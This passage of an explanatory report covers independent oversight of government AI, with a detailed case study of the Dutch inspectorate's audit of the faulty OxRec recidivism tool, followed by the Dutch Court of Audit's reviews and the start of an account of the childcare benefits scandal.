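# Independent oversight of AI used by governments

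## What independent oversight of government AI means

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort benefit claims, advise judges, answer questions from the public and support military operations. Independent oversight means that someone outside the project, with no stake in its success, checks whether these systems are safe, lawful and working. The overseer may be a privacy regulator, an audit office, a review committee at the centre of government, an office that a city council created for the purpose, or an institute that tests models. These bodies differ widely in what they can see and order.

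### What governments use AI for, and what its errors do

The oldest systems are rules-based: programmers turn a policy into fixed instructions, and the computer applies them to each file. Machine-learning models find patterns in past cases and produce a score or a prediction, such as the chance that a defendant will be arrested again. Generative models, the kind behind chatbots, write text. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, examined 200 uses of AI across 11 functions of government in *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*. It found that rules-based systems were long established, machine learning was used selectively and generative AI was still limited. The uses clustered in public services, civic participation and the courts. The OECD judged that all 200 could do some kind of harm if badly designed or used, and it warned that the sample does not represent government AI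 as a whole.

According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 41 US federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, five times the 2023 total, though clearer reporting rules explain part of the rise. Agencies marked 445 of these uses as high-impact, a label for systems whose output is the main basis for an outcome. The Department of Justice listed 170 uses that support law enforcement, and the Social Security Administration listed 17, about half its total, that support service delivery and benefits processing. Agencies list only what they can share publicly, so the lists include little military work. Brookings also cites Wall Street Journal reports that the Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude model, through a contract with the software company Palantir, in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela.

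Errors in government AI systems are harder for people to avoid than errors in film recommendations. Ben Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, places recommendation engines at the mild end of his scale of consequences. Their errors are mild because a customer who dislikes the suggestions can ignore them or cancel the service. People who need public benefits can't switch to another benefits office. *Recital 58* of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory introduction, describes people who apply for public assistance as typically dependent on it and in a vulnerable position towards the authorities. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that allocates limited hours of home care among people entitled to it, and an elderly person whom that system ranks too low can't turn to another council for care.

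The state can also fine people, detain them, stop their income or demand money back, as happened to Dutch parents in the childcare benefits scandal and to Australian welfare recipients under Robodebt, an automated debt scheme. *Remedying Public-Sector Algorithmic Harms* (Bunnell, 2021) describes American cases. In Colorado, more than 900 mistakes in a benefits system led to hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions on health cover, food stamps and welfare. In Michigan, an algorithm that matched food-aid recipients against felony warrants wrongly disqualified more than 19,000 people, without sufficient notice or a chance to be heard. The lack of notice matters as much as the matching error, because people who do not know why their payments stopped cannot point out the mistake. The difference from business is one of degree, since the same recital also covers essential private services, but few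 companies can punish people who have no option to go elsewhere.

### Assurance and the three stages of review

AI assurance means gathering and checking evidence that an AI system works as claimed, is safe enough and meets the rules that apply to it. It most closely resembles a financial audit. An auditor checks the claims in a company's accounts against invoices, and a reviewer of an AI system looks for evidence to support the claims in the vendor's brochure and the agency's business case. *Towards algorithm auditing* also compares the two and predicts an industry that will give formal assurance that algorithms are legal, ethical and safe.

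Reviewers have to choose their evidence carefully. Suppose a fraud model screens 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It flags 900 of the fraudulent claims and 4,950 (5%) of the honest ones. The vendor can truthfully advertise that the model classifies 95% of claims correctly, yet about 85% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. A reviewer therefore has to ask how many honest people are flagged and what the agency does to them next, since a stopped payment can do much more harm than a phone call.

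Vendors and deploying agencies (the public bodies that use a system in their own work and answer for the results) should do their own assurance. Assurance becomes independent oversight when an outsider does the checking or reviews the checks that vendors and agencies have done.

Outsiders can oversee a government AI system at three stages: design, implementation and evaluation. This scheme comes largely from Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. *Algorithmic Accountability* (Shneiderman, 2017), a lecture at the Alan Turing Institute, called the three forms of oversight planning oversight, continuous monitoring and retrospective analysis. *Independent Oversight*, guidance from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, has nearly the same list: planning review, continuous monitoring, and analysis of failures or near misses.

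**Design.** On the radio programme behind Science Friday's *Can You Hold an Algorithm Accountable?*, Shneiderman compared planning review to a zoning board, which examines the plans of a house before anyone builds it. For a government system this is a pre-deployment review. The reviewer would ask for:

- a statement of the system's purpose and the law that permits it;
- an impact assessment, which records whom the system may affect, how badly, and what the agency will do about it;
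- an account of where the training data came from;
- test results for each group of people the system will judge, with false alarms and misses counted separately;
- the contract. Shneiderman complained in the same interview that most software contracts hold the developer harmless for failures, and a public buyer ought to know whether it has signed such a clause.

Changes are easy to make at this stage because nobody has yet reorganised an office around the system. The evidence is also at its most limited, since it comes from tests and old files.

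**Implementation.** Once the system handles real cases, the outside overseer monitors it. Shneiderman's model for this is the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which supervises banks continuously. One test at the start is not enough, as Shneiderman shows with Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu outbreaks. It worked at first but lost its accuracy because its programmers had not foreseen changes in search algorithms, users' behaviour and the wider setting. Google eventually withdrew it. A benefits model can lose accuracy in the same way when the job market or the rules change. The evidence at this stage is a running record of accuracy by month and by group, changes of software version, complaints, appeals and how many of them succeed, and how often staff depart from the system's advice. The campaign group Privacy International asks public authorities to log successes, failures,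 accuracy, purpose and outcome throughout a technology's use, and wants an independent body to audit it regularly and consult the people affected.

A **retrospective evaluation** examines what a system did and why, after a period of use or after a failure. Shneiderman's example is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane, train and boat accidents and whose independent reports have done much to make flying safer. In *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?*, Shneiderman (2023) raised the idea of an equivalent for algorithms and asked whether existing regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration, could do the work instead. Investigators need the logs of individual decisions, the version of the model in use at the time, the case files, and any warnings that staff gave their superiors. Most of this exists only if someone arranged to keep it, so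 the audit model in University of Maryland's *Making AI safe with independent audits*, which Shneiderman co-wrote, includes audit trails that capture the context of a failure, much as a flight recorder does.

One weakness of the aviation comparison is that a crash is obvious, whereas a wrongly refused claim looks just like a rightly refused one. The person refused may not challenge the decision because they are ill or poor, or because they assume the office knows best. Bunnell argues that many algorithmic harms are never discovered. A government that waits for failures before it investigates will therefore find only the obvious ones. Reviewers of benefit systems have to look for errors, for instance by having trained staff redo a random sample of decisions from the file.

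### Why a human signature is not enough

Many governments respond to worries about AI by having a person make the final decision, which is a simpler safeguard than independent oversight. EDPS (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Outside review would matter much less if human oversight worked reliably.

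In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green tested the idea of human oversight against the research. He collected 41 laws, guidance papers and other policy documents from around the world and sorted them by what they demand. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion to depart from the algorithm. Seven go further and ask for "meaningful" human involvement, which roughly means that the person can disagree with the system, understands how it works and weighs other information too.

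None of the three works well. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having a clerk approve whatever appears on the screen. Discretion also works poorly, because people tend to defer to a machine and check less, a habit called automation bias. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often override algorithms that recommend release, and the research Green cites finds them harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Several experiments found that explanations meant to help people understand the system made them trust its advice more, even when the advice was wrong.

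Green's second charge is that requiring a human to decide makes a doubtful system look safe to buy, and shifts blame to the person using it when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The people who chose to buy and use it faced much less scrutiny than the detective who relied on it.

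Green would put the burden on institutions instead. Before an agency adopts an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it would have to publish a written justification that answers two questions. The first is whether the algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all. Some uses would be ruled out however accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, the answer depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in tests. People should decide alone when a decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, while the algorithm can take the main role when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. The second question is whether people can in fact oversee the algorithm. Green asks for experiments to test this, first with lay volunteers and then with the officials who would use the algorithm, followed by monitoring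 after launch. The agency could not start using the algorithm until the public or an elected body had approved the justification. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

Defenders of human oversight can accept nearly all this evidence and still resist the conclusion. Most of the studies measure people in poor conditions, with the machine's answer already in front of them. Conditions can change. Green reports that people do better when they must commit to a view before they see the algorithm's, and that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. In a hiring experiment, *Michael is better than Mehmet*, participants showed the usual deference to a biased system, but those with a warmer view of the candidates it marked down seemed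 likelier to notice the bias and correct it. The law has moved too. As *Beyond Automation*, an article on AI in medicine, summarises the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively and stay alert to automation bias, and users must assign the task to staff with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. (For the high-risk uses that include public benefits, these duties start on 2 December 2027, after a postponement that McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* describes.)

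Institutions consist of people, so they can fail for the same reasons individual overseers do. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* distinguishes two levels of oversight and finds that incompetence and wrong incentives can occur at both. It proposes six design principles to make human oversight work, and discusses Green's written report under the first, justification. Institutions also work at a distance from individual cases. A caseworker might notice that one claimant's file contains another man's wages, but a committee that approved the system months earlier will not.

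Green has answers to some of this. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Agencies buy algorithms because they predict better than staff do, then ask the same staff to catch the mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction unaided. Even a perfect checker would not fix a system that is unjust when it is accurate. But Green does not propose removing the human check, and on the evidence he is right to keep it. An agency should have to show that this check works, as it would for any other component, with figures on how often staff override the system and how often they are right to. This becomes more important as governments move from scores to AI agents, which carry out chains of actions by themselves. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that such agents require more than a human in the loop, and they treat auditing afterwards, real-time monitoring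 and steering as separate practices.

Under Green's plan, the agency writes its own justification, and the council or the public then judges it. Few councillors can tell a sound validation study from a poor one, so the plan also needs an expert with no stake in the outcome to review the study for them.

### The parts of independence

Nearly every oversight body calls itself independent, so the word is useful only when broken into questions that a reader can answer from a statute, a budget or a contract.

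| Question | Answer that protects the reviewer | Answer that weakens the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses the head? | The legislature, for a fixed term, with dismissal only for stated causes | A minister or mayor whose departments use the systems, at will |
| Who sets the budget? | The legislature, as a separate item | The deploying agency or its parent ministry |
| Who chooses the cases? | The reviewer, on its own initiative | Agencies, by deciding what to submit |
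| Who can see the data and code? | The reviewer, by legal right, including what vendors hold | Whoever the agency or vendor agrees to let in |
| Who may publish? | The reviewer, subject to narrow rules on secrecy | The agency, which can edit or delay |

A body can do well on one row and badly on another. Funding is a common weak point because a finance ministry can shrink a watchdog without changing its legal mandate. Poland's digital ministry, for example, recently planned a fully independent authority to enforce the EU's AI Act, but according to interface, a think tank, the finance ministry's objections to the cost led to a much less ambitious design.

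Reviews of AI differ from older kinds of inspection most in access, because the system under review often belongs to a company. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the American federal AI systems that were in full use and whose origins agencies disclosed. Bunnell describes how courts have protected vendors' code as a trade secret even when the state uses it to decide people's benefits. A reviewer with a right to inspect only the agency's files may find that the agency has never seen the code either. Agencies can fix this by writing access into the contract when they buy a system, and they seldom get as good a chance later.

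Citizens seem to see the need for independence from politicians without much prompting. *Community perspectives on the benefits and risks* reports on four citizens' juries about the use of large linked datasets to track infectious disease. Jurors who favoured adding automated analysis wanted an independent officer, set up by statute like an ombudsman or privacy commissioner, to audit the system. All of them wanted legislation to protect the independence of the bodies running it, because they feared politicians would misuse it.

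A reviewer can be free of all influence and still have no way to make anyone act on its findings, which is why Shneiderman listed the power to demand evidence and the power to enforce recommendations alongside the degree of independence. Binding power is the legal authority to stop, change or penalise the use of a system, rather than advise on it.

### Regulators, agencies, auditors and testers

In regulator-led oversight, a body outside the deploying agency has legal powers to demand information and order changes. The usual example is a data protection authority that can forbid a ministry from processing people's records. In agency-led oversight, which takes place within the executive, the deploying agency reviews its own systems or a central agency sets rules that other agencies must follow. These insiders know the work and can step in while the design is still easy to change, but they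 ultimately answer to the same ministers who want the system launched.

Some writers use "agency-led" in another sense, to mean oversight by a new agency that specialises in AI. *AI Regulatory Entity Options Memo Placemat* (2023), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, lists the advantages of such an agency as concentrated expertise and a view across sectors, and the disadvantages as cost, delay and difficulty hiring. SCSP's longer *AI Regulatory Options Memo* (2023) adds a US constitutional limit: executive and independent agencies cannot compel each other, so a new body could not impose one standard on the whole government. Poland's government chose a single new body. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*, it reasoned that AI specialists are too scarce for every existing regulator to hire its own. Bunnell wants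 states and cities to create Algorithmic Transparency Commissions with powers to make rules, hear cases and enforce the results. Oversight by such a body is regulator-led if the law places the body outside the agencies it checks and lets it give them orders.

Auditors and technical testers fit neither description, because they report findings but cannot issue orders. An audit office examines government bodies and tells the legislature or the public what it found. For example, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress. Its *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) began with a request from members of Congress and found that reported AI uses at 11 agencies had nearly doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110. Staff at a testing institute run trials on the model itself, try to make it misbehave and record the results. Neither auditors nor testers can switch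 a system off, so their influence depends on whether a regulator, a minister or a parliamentary committee reads the findings and has the authority to act on them.

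## How Dutch inspectors and auditors check algorithms already in use

In 2025, the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate (Inspectie JenV) investigated algorithms for the first time, examining the tools that the probation service uses to predict who will reoffend. Its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), came out in February 2026. The inspectors found that the main tool, OxRec, had miscalculated the risk since the service adopted it in 2018. The inspectorate is part of the justice ministry, which is also responsible for the probation service, but it works as an independent supervisor. Its staff could read the program code. The Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, has checked algorithms across central government.

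### What OxRec predicts and who reads the result

Three organisations do probation work in the Netherlands: a branch of the Salvation Army, a foundation that specialises in addiction, and Reclassering Nederland. Their officers advise prosecutors, judges and the prison service on suspects and convicted people. The advice covers the person's circumstances, the risk of reoffending, and conditions that might reduce that risk, such as treatment or a ban on visiting a certain place. Prosecutors may rely on it when demanding a sentence, and judges may weigh it when deciding on prison or early release.

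An officer first completes a questionnaire on nine areas of life, including housing, money and addiction, and then fills in OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool. OxRec uses thirteen facts about a person, such as age, sex, work and drug use, to estimate the chance of a new offence within one year and within two years. It gives a separate figure for violent offences. For offences of any kind, a chance below 30% counts as low, 30% to 50% as medium and anything higher as high. For violent offences, the limits are 10% and 30%. The software copies the percentage and the category into the officer's report, through which they reach the court. The inspectors found 97 published rulings that refer to OxRec, but Dutch courts publish only some of their rulings.

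Probation officers used OxRec about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. Use seems to have been steady, since Inspectie JenV (2020) counted just over 42,000 probation reports in 2019. At that rate, the probation service ran OxRec roughly 300,000 times before it repaired the worst fault in autumn 2025.

### How the inspectors tested it

The inspectors worked from January to October 2025. They read scientific studies, policy papers and training material, asked for usage figures, and interviewed managers, privacy officers, programmers and five officers who use the tool. They also examined the source code, functional design and version history, and compared the code with the formulas published by OxRec's developers. Outside critics could read the formulas but could not check whether the service's software followed them.

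To measure how far the service's software differed from the published model, the inspectors listed every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the risk for each combination twice, once as the developers intended and once as the software did it. This comparison does not test how well the published model predicts Dutch reoffending, so the inspectors relied on earlier research for that.

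### The swapped formulas

Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, tested OxRec on 15,401 Dutch people whom the service had assessed in 2011 and 2012. Within two years, 44% of the released prisoners had committed a new offence, against 28% of those who had not been in prison. The researchers therefore published one formula for prisoners and another for everyone else. The probation service's software applied each formula to the wrong group. (The press release and some news reports describe a swap between convicted people and suspects, but the code distinguishes people by whether they have been in prison.)

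Each answer carries a weight, positive if it raises the risk and negative if it lowers it, and the software adds the weights into a total, W. The chance of any new offence within two years is then:

- for prisoners, 1 − 0.4450^exp(0.8604 × (W − 0.039));
- for people not in prison, 1 − 0.5612^exp(0.7741 × (W − 0.039)).

The numbers 0.4450 and 0.5612 are the shares of the two groups that the model predicts will not reoffend within two years when the part in brackets equals zero. The share is lower for prisoners, so their formula gives a higher risk for nearly any total in brackets.

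Daan and Bram are two invented men. Daan is a suspect who lives at home, and Bram has served a year in prison. The weights happen to cancel out for each of them, so W is 0.

| | Correct result | Result with the formulas swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Daan, not in prison | 43%, medium | 54%, high |
| Bram, a year in prison | 54%, high | 43%, medium |

Daan's answers are the same in both columns, but the prosecutor now sees him rated as high risk. Bram is rated as a lower risk than the model was designed to rate him, which could count in his favour when a judge considers his release.

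The code contained two smaller mistakes. It treated prisoners who had served less than six months as if they had never been in prison. The swap then gave them the prisoners' formula, which was the right one, so the two errors cancelled out. The general formula also used the wrong weight for drug misuse, 0.512 instead of 0.571. If Bram misused drugs and his 54% had been calculated with the correct weight, the wrong weight would lower it by less than two points. A difference that small changes someone's category only when they are close to a limit.

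### A Swedish model with parts missing

OxRec's weights come from data on 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons at some point between 2001 and 2009. In 2025, the Dutch probation service used them on prisoners, people with other sentences and suspects who had not been convicted. The original model predicted far too much reoffending in the Netherlands, so the developers lowered the results for the Dutch version but kept the Swedish weights.

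OxRec also distinguished reoffenders from non-reoffenders less well in the Netherlands than in Sweden. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, so 0.5 is no better than chance. OxRec's AUC was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands. Fazel and colleagues call the Dutch result moderate, while the inspectors call it limited.

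Eleven of the thirteen variables are defined differently, which may explain part of the loss. For example, the Swedish data counted people as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas Dutch officers also count volunteering and caring for children.

The Dutch data did not record severe mental illness, such as psychosis, so the developers left it out of their validation. The service then built software that scores every person as not having such an illness. An officer who knows that a client has psychosis cannot enter this, and OxRec rates the client's risk too low. The service left out migration background on purpose, to avoid direct discrimination. The software gives everyone 30.75% of the weight for migrants, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background. The weight is negative, so this slightly lowers everyone's score. Inspectie JenV accepts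 such averages in a study of a whole population but objects to them in an assessment of one person.

The inspectors think the service should have retrained the model on Dutch data, either during the validation or later with the records it had collected since 2018. Fazel and colleagues had judged new weights unnecessary because, after their adjustment, the predicted number of reoffenders matched the actual number. They added that adjustment would not be enough in a country where the individual risk factors work very differently. The inspectors' argument is stronger for a tool that judges individuals, since the total can be correct even if the tool overestimates some people's risk and underestimates others'. Fazel and colleagues also warned in the 2019 study that OxRec measures risk only once, at release, and cannot monitor it in the community, yet the service used it during supervision as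 well as for advice.

### What "21%", "20%" and "a quarter" measure

In the simulation, the software never produced exactly the intended percentage. Many errors were too small to matter, so the inspectors also counted how often an error changed the category.

| Share of the 2.9 million combinations | Any offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
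| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The main figure of 21% is therefore the share of possible combinations that were placed in the wrong category for general reoffending. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) rounds this figure when it reports that the system is wrong 20% of the time. The press release, reposted as Inspectie JenV's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), instead refers to "approximately a quarter of the recommendations", a result that does not appear in the full report. A combination can have the wrong category for general reoffending, for violence or for both, so the share with at least one wrong category must lie between 21% and about 27%. The quarter may come from this combined share, but the inspectors did not publish it. They also did not examine any actual recommendations for this purpose, so the press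 release's statement about recommendations goes beyond what they measured.

Counting combinations instead of people also affects how often the software appears to understate or overstate risk. It understated the general risk in 75% of the combinations, by 4.9 percentage points on average, and overstated it in the rest, by 6.2 points on average. The press release and the news coverage stressed the understatement and its danger to the public. But counting every combination once gives a sentence of two years or more the same weight as one of under six months. Among the released prisoners whom Fazel and colleagues studied, 76% had served under six months and only 4% had served two years or more.

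In that Dutch sample, by contrast, the swap would have raised the scores of nearly all the 6,329 people who had not been in prison and lowered them for about 2,000 prisoners with longer sentences. Almost 7,000 prisoners with short sentences would have got the right formula by accident. The people assessed since 2018 may be a different mix, and the omission of mental illness and the drug error push scores down. Still, OxRec may well have overstated more people's risk than it understated.

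If the service has kept the officers' answers, it can run them through the corrected formulas and count how many people received the wrong category. It would miss errors that depend on a severe illness nobody recorded.

### Neighbourhood, income and the warning of 2020

OxRec uses a person's income and a neighbourhood score that the software derives from their postcode. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned in a Dutch legal journal that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background. The score can then act as a proxy, or stand-in, for ethnicity, which the model is not supposed to use.

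The service replied that OxRec does not ask about ethnicity. Dekker, the minister responsible, gave the same answer to questions from Van Nispen, a member of parliament (Van Nispen and Dekker, 2020, *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP) aan de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming*). Dekker wrote that the score selects people by socio-economic status and makes the prediction more reliable. Neither reply dealt with the objection, because other information can act as a proxy for ethnicity even when nobody asks about it.

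The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body, regards both variables as likely proxies for race or nationality. Under its test, an agency may use them only if it can show that they substantially improve the predictions, that no reasonable alternative exists and that the benefits outweigh the harm. The service had never compared OxRec with and without the two variables, but it had defended the neighbourhood score by pointing out that the score changes the result by only 0 to 2% on average. The inspectors reasoned that a variable with so little effect is unlikely to improve the predictions substantially. They concluded that the current use of both variables breaks the ban on discrimination.

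Jessica Westerik, the director of Reclassering Nederland, told the current affairs programme Nieuwsuur that the service had taken the 2020 warning "very seriously", and that there was enough scientific evidence at the time to treat neighbourhood and income as relevant. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), state secretary Van Bruggen, a junior minister, agreed that ignoring such factors can make an estimate less realistic, and promised to remove a variable only if an inquiry shows that it discriminates without justification.

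The decision to use the two variables should depend on how much accuracy they add and who is harmed by their use, and the service had six years to work this out. Both variables are associated with reoffending, but that is not enough to justify using them. Ethnicity may be associated with it too, and the service rightly refuses to use that.

### How much officers relied on the score

The service describes OxRec as a mirror in which officers check their own judgement, and its training material says they may depart from the result. They have to give reasons if they do. A training podcast told officers that their own judgement was as reliable as a coin toss, and suggested they might adjust it when OxRec's percentage was close to the next category.

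The order of the work adds to the pressure, because OxRec is the last form before the final assessment. Officers see its result immediately before they have to enter their own. Green's evidence supports having officers give their view first.

Officers' final judgements matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases. That figure alone does not show whether they followed the tool or reached the same view independently. Inspectie JenV interviewed five officers. Some said OxRec counted as much as their own estimate and could decide a doubtful case. Others said they still had to give full reasons and could certainly depart from it. Researchers at VU Amsterdam had found in 2021 that the OxRec score and the criminal record influenced officers' general assessments most, and that OxRec was the strongest factor for violence.

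The EU AI Act bans systems that predict crimes solely by profiling people. The inspectors concluded that the ban does not cover OxRec, because an officer makes the final assessment, and that the system counts as high-risk instead. This reasoning becomes weaker the more closely officers follow the score.

### The suspension and the government's response

The inspectors told the heads of the three probation organisations their first findings in July 2025. The service fixed the swap that autumn but kept using OxRec until the report came out on 12 February 2026. At the usual rate, officers would have run it about 25,000 more times in those seven months. *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026) shows that the ministry had also known since mid-2025. Van Bruggen defended the delay, saying that the quality of the service's advice would have suffered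 without time to agree new ways of working.

The service itself decided to suspend OxRec, without an order from Inspectie JenV. The inspectorate had written that it would be "logical" to repair all the faults as soon as possible and to halt OxRec if that took too long, and it acknowledged the service's warning that a halt would badly disrupt its work. Its formal recommendations were to put someone in charge of the algorithms, validate and retrain them regularly, check the software after every change, obey the law and report progress every six months. The service accepted them all.

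In its reply to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the Ministry of Justice and Security promised a full check of the software before OxRec returns. The probation service had also commissioned the privacy assessment that EU data protection law requires. It had never done one for OxRec, and an older assessment of the advisory process did not mention algorithms. Until OxRec returns, officers rely on the questionnaire and have a colleague review their advice. The ministry expected to report on progress in autumn 2026.

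It is unclear whether the pause harms the public. Fazel and colleagues knew of only one randomised trial of such tools, which covered psychiatric outpatients. In that trial, violent crime was worse in the settings that added a structured risk tool to their routine assessment.

Both state secretaries who handled the affair said that nobody can now establish whether the errors changed any advice, because nobody can reconstruct an officer's judgement. They are right about the judgement, but the service could still recalculate the scores and then reopen the files of people whose category was wrong, starting with anyone still in prison. Van Bruggen answered no when asked whether any cases were known in which the algorithm had demonstrably led to an unjustly heavy sentence. This offers little reassurance, because the inspectors did not study the effect on sentences and the government had ruled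 out reconstructing it. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an internal note to the previous state secretary, described the stakes more openly, stating that probation advice influences decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial.

### Why the faults lasted

Several people examined OxRec between 2018 and 2025, but none compared the program with the published formulas. Fazel and colleagues had validated the formulas, and Van Dijck criticised the choice of variables. When Van Nispen asked in 2020 whether the service understood the source code, Dekker answered that the developers had published their methods in open scientific journals. The model had been published, but the mistakes were in the service's own software.

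The inspectorate also missed them in *Op maat adviseren*, an earlier report on the quality of probation advice. Inspectorate staff interviewed 151 probation workers, studied 58 files and found the advice generally good. They checked that officers had filled in the compulsory fields and recorded the officers' assurance that every report was based on a scientifically sound instrument.

Officers could not easily tell that the scores were wrong, because a risk of 54% is as believable as one of 43% and the software did not show them which answers had produced a score. They also often never find out whether the people they assess commit another crime, so they could not learn from experience that the tool was inaccurate.

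Nobody in the service was responsible for the algorithms. Knowledge was spread across three organisations, which ran too few software tests and never repeated the validation. Most of the faults could have been found before the launch, and several of those could also have been found afterwards.

| Fault | Pre-deployment review | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped formulas | Enter a few invented people and compare the results with the published formulas | From 2020, compare two-year predictions with actual reoffending, separately for prisoners and others |
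| Short-term prisoners treated as non-prisoners | Include a test case for each length of sentence | Invisible as long as the swap hid it |
| Wrong drug weight | Compare each weight in the code with the published one | Unlikely to show, because the effect is so small |
| Severe mental illness left out | Ask what the software does with a client who has psychosis | Ask officers which important facts they cannot enter |
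| Swedish weights and changed definitions | Retrain the model on Dutch data | Repeat the validation every few years |
| Neighbourhood and income | Measure accuracy with and without them | Compare errors between groups |

The tests for the swap would have taken an afternoon. They are still needed, because repairing only the swap would have activated the error about short sentences, and the algorithm would have started applying the wrong formula to prisoners who had served under six months. The ministry reported that the service had repaired the swap and made a few other changes, but did not list the other changes.

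### The Court of Audit's wider checks

The inspectors spent ten months on one service. The Court of Audit covers far more of the government but, like the American GAO, cannot give orders. *Understanding Algorithms* (2021) sets out the court's audit framework, which any agency can also use on itself. Auditors ask who is responsible for an algorithm and what it is for, whether the model and its data are sound, whether the agency protects privacy, and whether it controls access to the software and changes to it. All four parts include ethical questions. The framework would have suited OxRec well, because its questions about responsibility and testing changes cover the gaps that the inspectors later found.

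The court applied the framework in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) and found that three of the nine met all the basic requirements. The police did not check for bias in an algorithm that predicts where and when crime is likely. The national office for identity data had outsourced an algorithm that judges passport photographs and could not verify for itself that the algorithm worked properly. The justice ministry's migration department had also outsourced its algorithm without settling who was responsible for what. These results are now four years old, and OxRec was not among the nine.

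For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the court used a survey instead of audits, and 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems. They had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems already in use, and only about 5% of all the systems appeared in the public algorithm register. The survey covered much more than the court's nine audits, but it relied on what agencies chose to report and how they described it.

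The court also saw that agencies have an incentive to label their systems low risk. The AI Act requires documentation, logging, human oversight and an assessment of fundamental rights for high-risk systems but very little for low-risk ones, and an agency usually makes the first classification itself. The official who chooses the label may also have to find the staff and money to meet the requirements, and an outsider who sees only the label has no reason to object.

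An agency can avoid even more work by deciding that its system is not AI. The probation service told Inspectie JenV that OxRec was not an AI system because it does not keep learning while in use, so the service did nothing to prepare for the AI Act. The inspectors replied that a system does not have to keep learning to count as AI under the Act, and that OxRec's weights were learned from data. On their reading, most of the Act's duties apply to OxRec from August 2030, because it was already in use. The legal article *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening* calls the inspectorate's opinions authoritative, although a draft law would make the Dutch Data Protection Authority the supervisor of high-risk uses. The ministry has not accepted the classification and says that the service is still studying whether the Act applies.

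Risky tools can fall outside the AI Act even when they are classified honestly. The service uses three other instruments, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Officers answer questions, add up points and read off a risk category. The inspectors found no errors in the software and agreed that the tools are not AI, because people devised the scoring rules. But nobody had validated STABLE-2007 or ACUTE-2007 on a Dutch population, and the Dutch validation of STATIC-99R used data from 1995 to 2002. On STATIC-99R, "high" begins at a 19.6% chance of reoffending, compared with 50% for general reoffending on OxRec, and officers see only the category, not the percentage. Their final judgements match these tools in 82% of cases, more often than they match OxRec. The service still uses all three, and the AI Act will still not apply to them in 2030.

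## The Dutch Data Protection Authority and the EU AI Act

Inspectie JenV could only advise the probation service to halt OxRec. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP) has binding power over public bodies. It enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and can warn a ministry, fine it or forbid it to process people's data. Since 2023 the AP has also coordinated the supervision of algorithms across sectors, and a draft law would make it the main Dutch enforcer of the EU AI Act. Its longest struggle has been with the tax authority.

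### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether the parents were entitled to it. To decide whom to check, its benefits department used a risk model trained on earlier correct and incorrect applications. The model scored each application partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, without seeing what had raised the score.

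A high score only led to a check. Officials then ruined parents by stopping payments and demanding back a whole year's benefit over small paperwork mistakes. The affair affected tens of thousands of parents, many with a migration background, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

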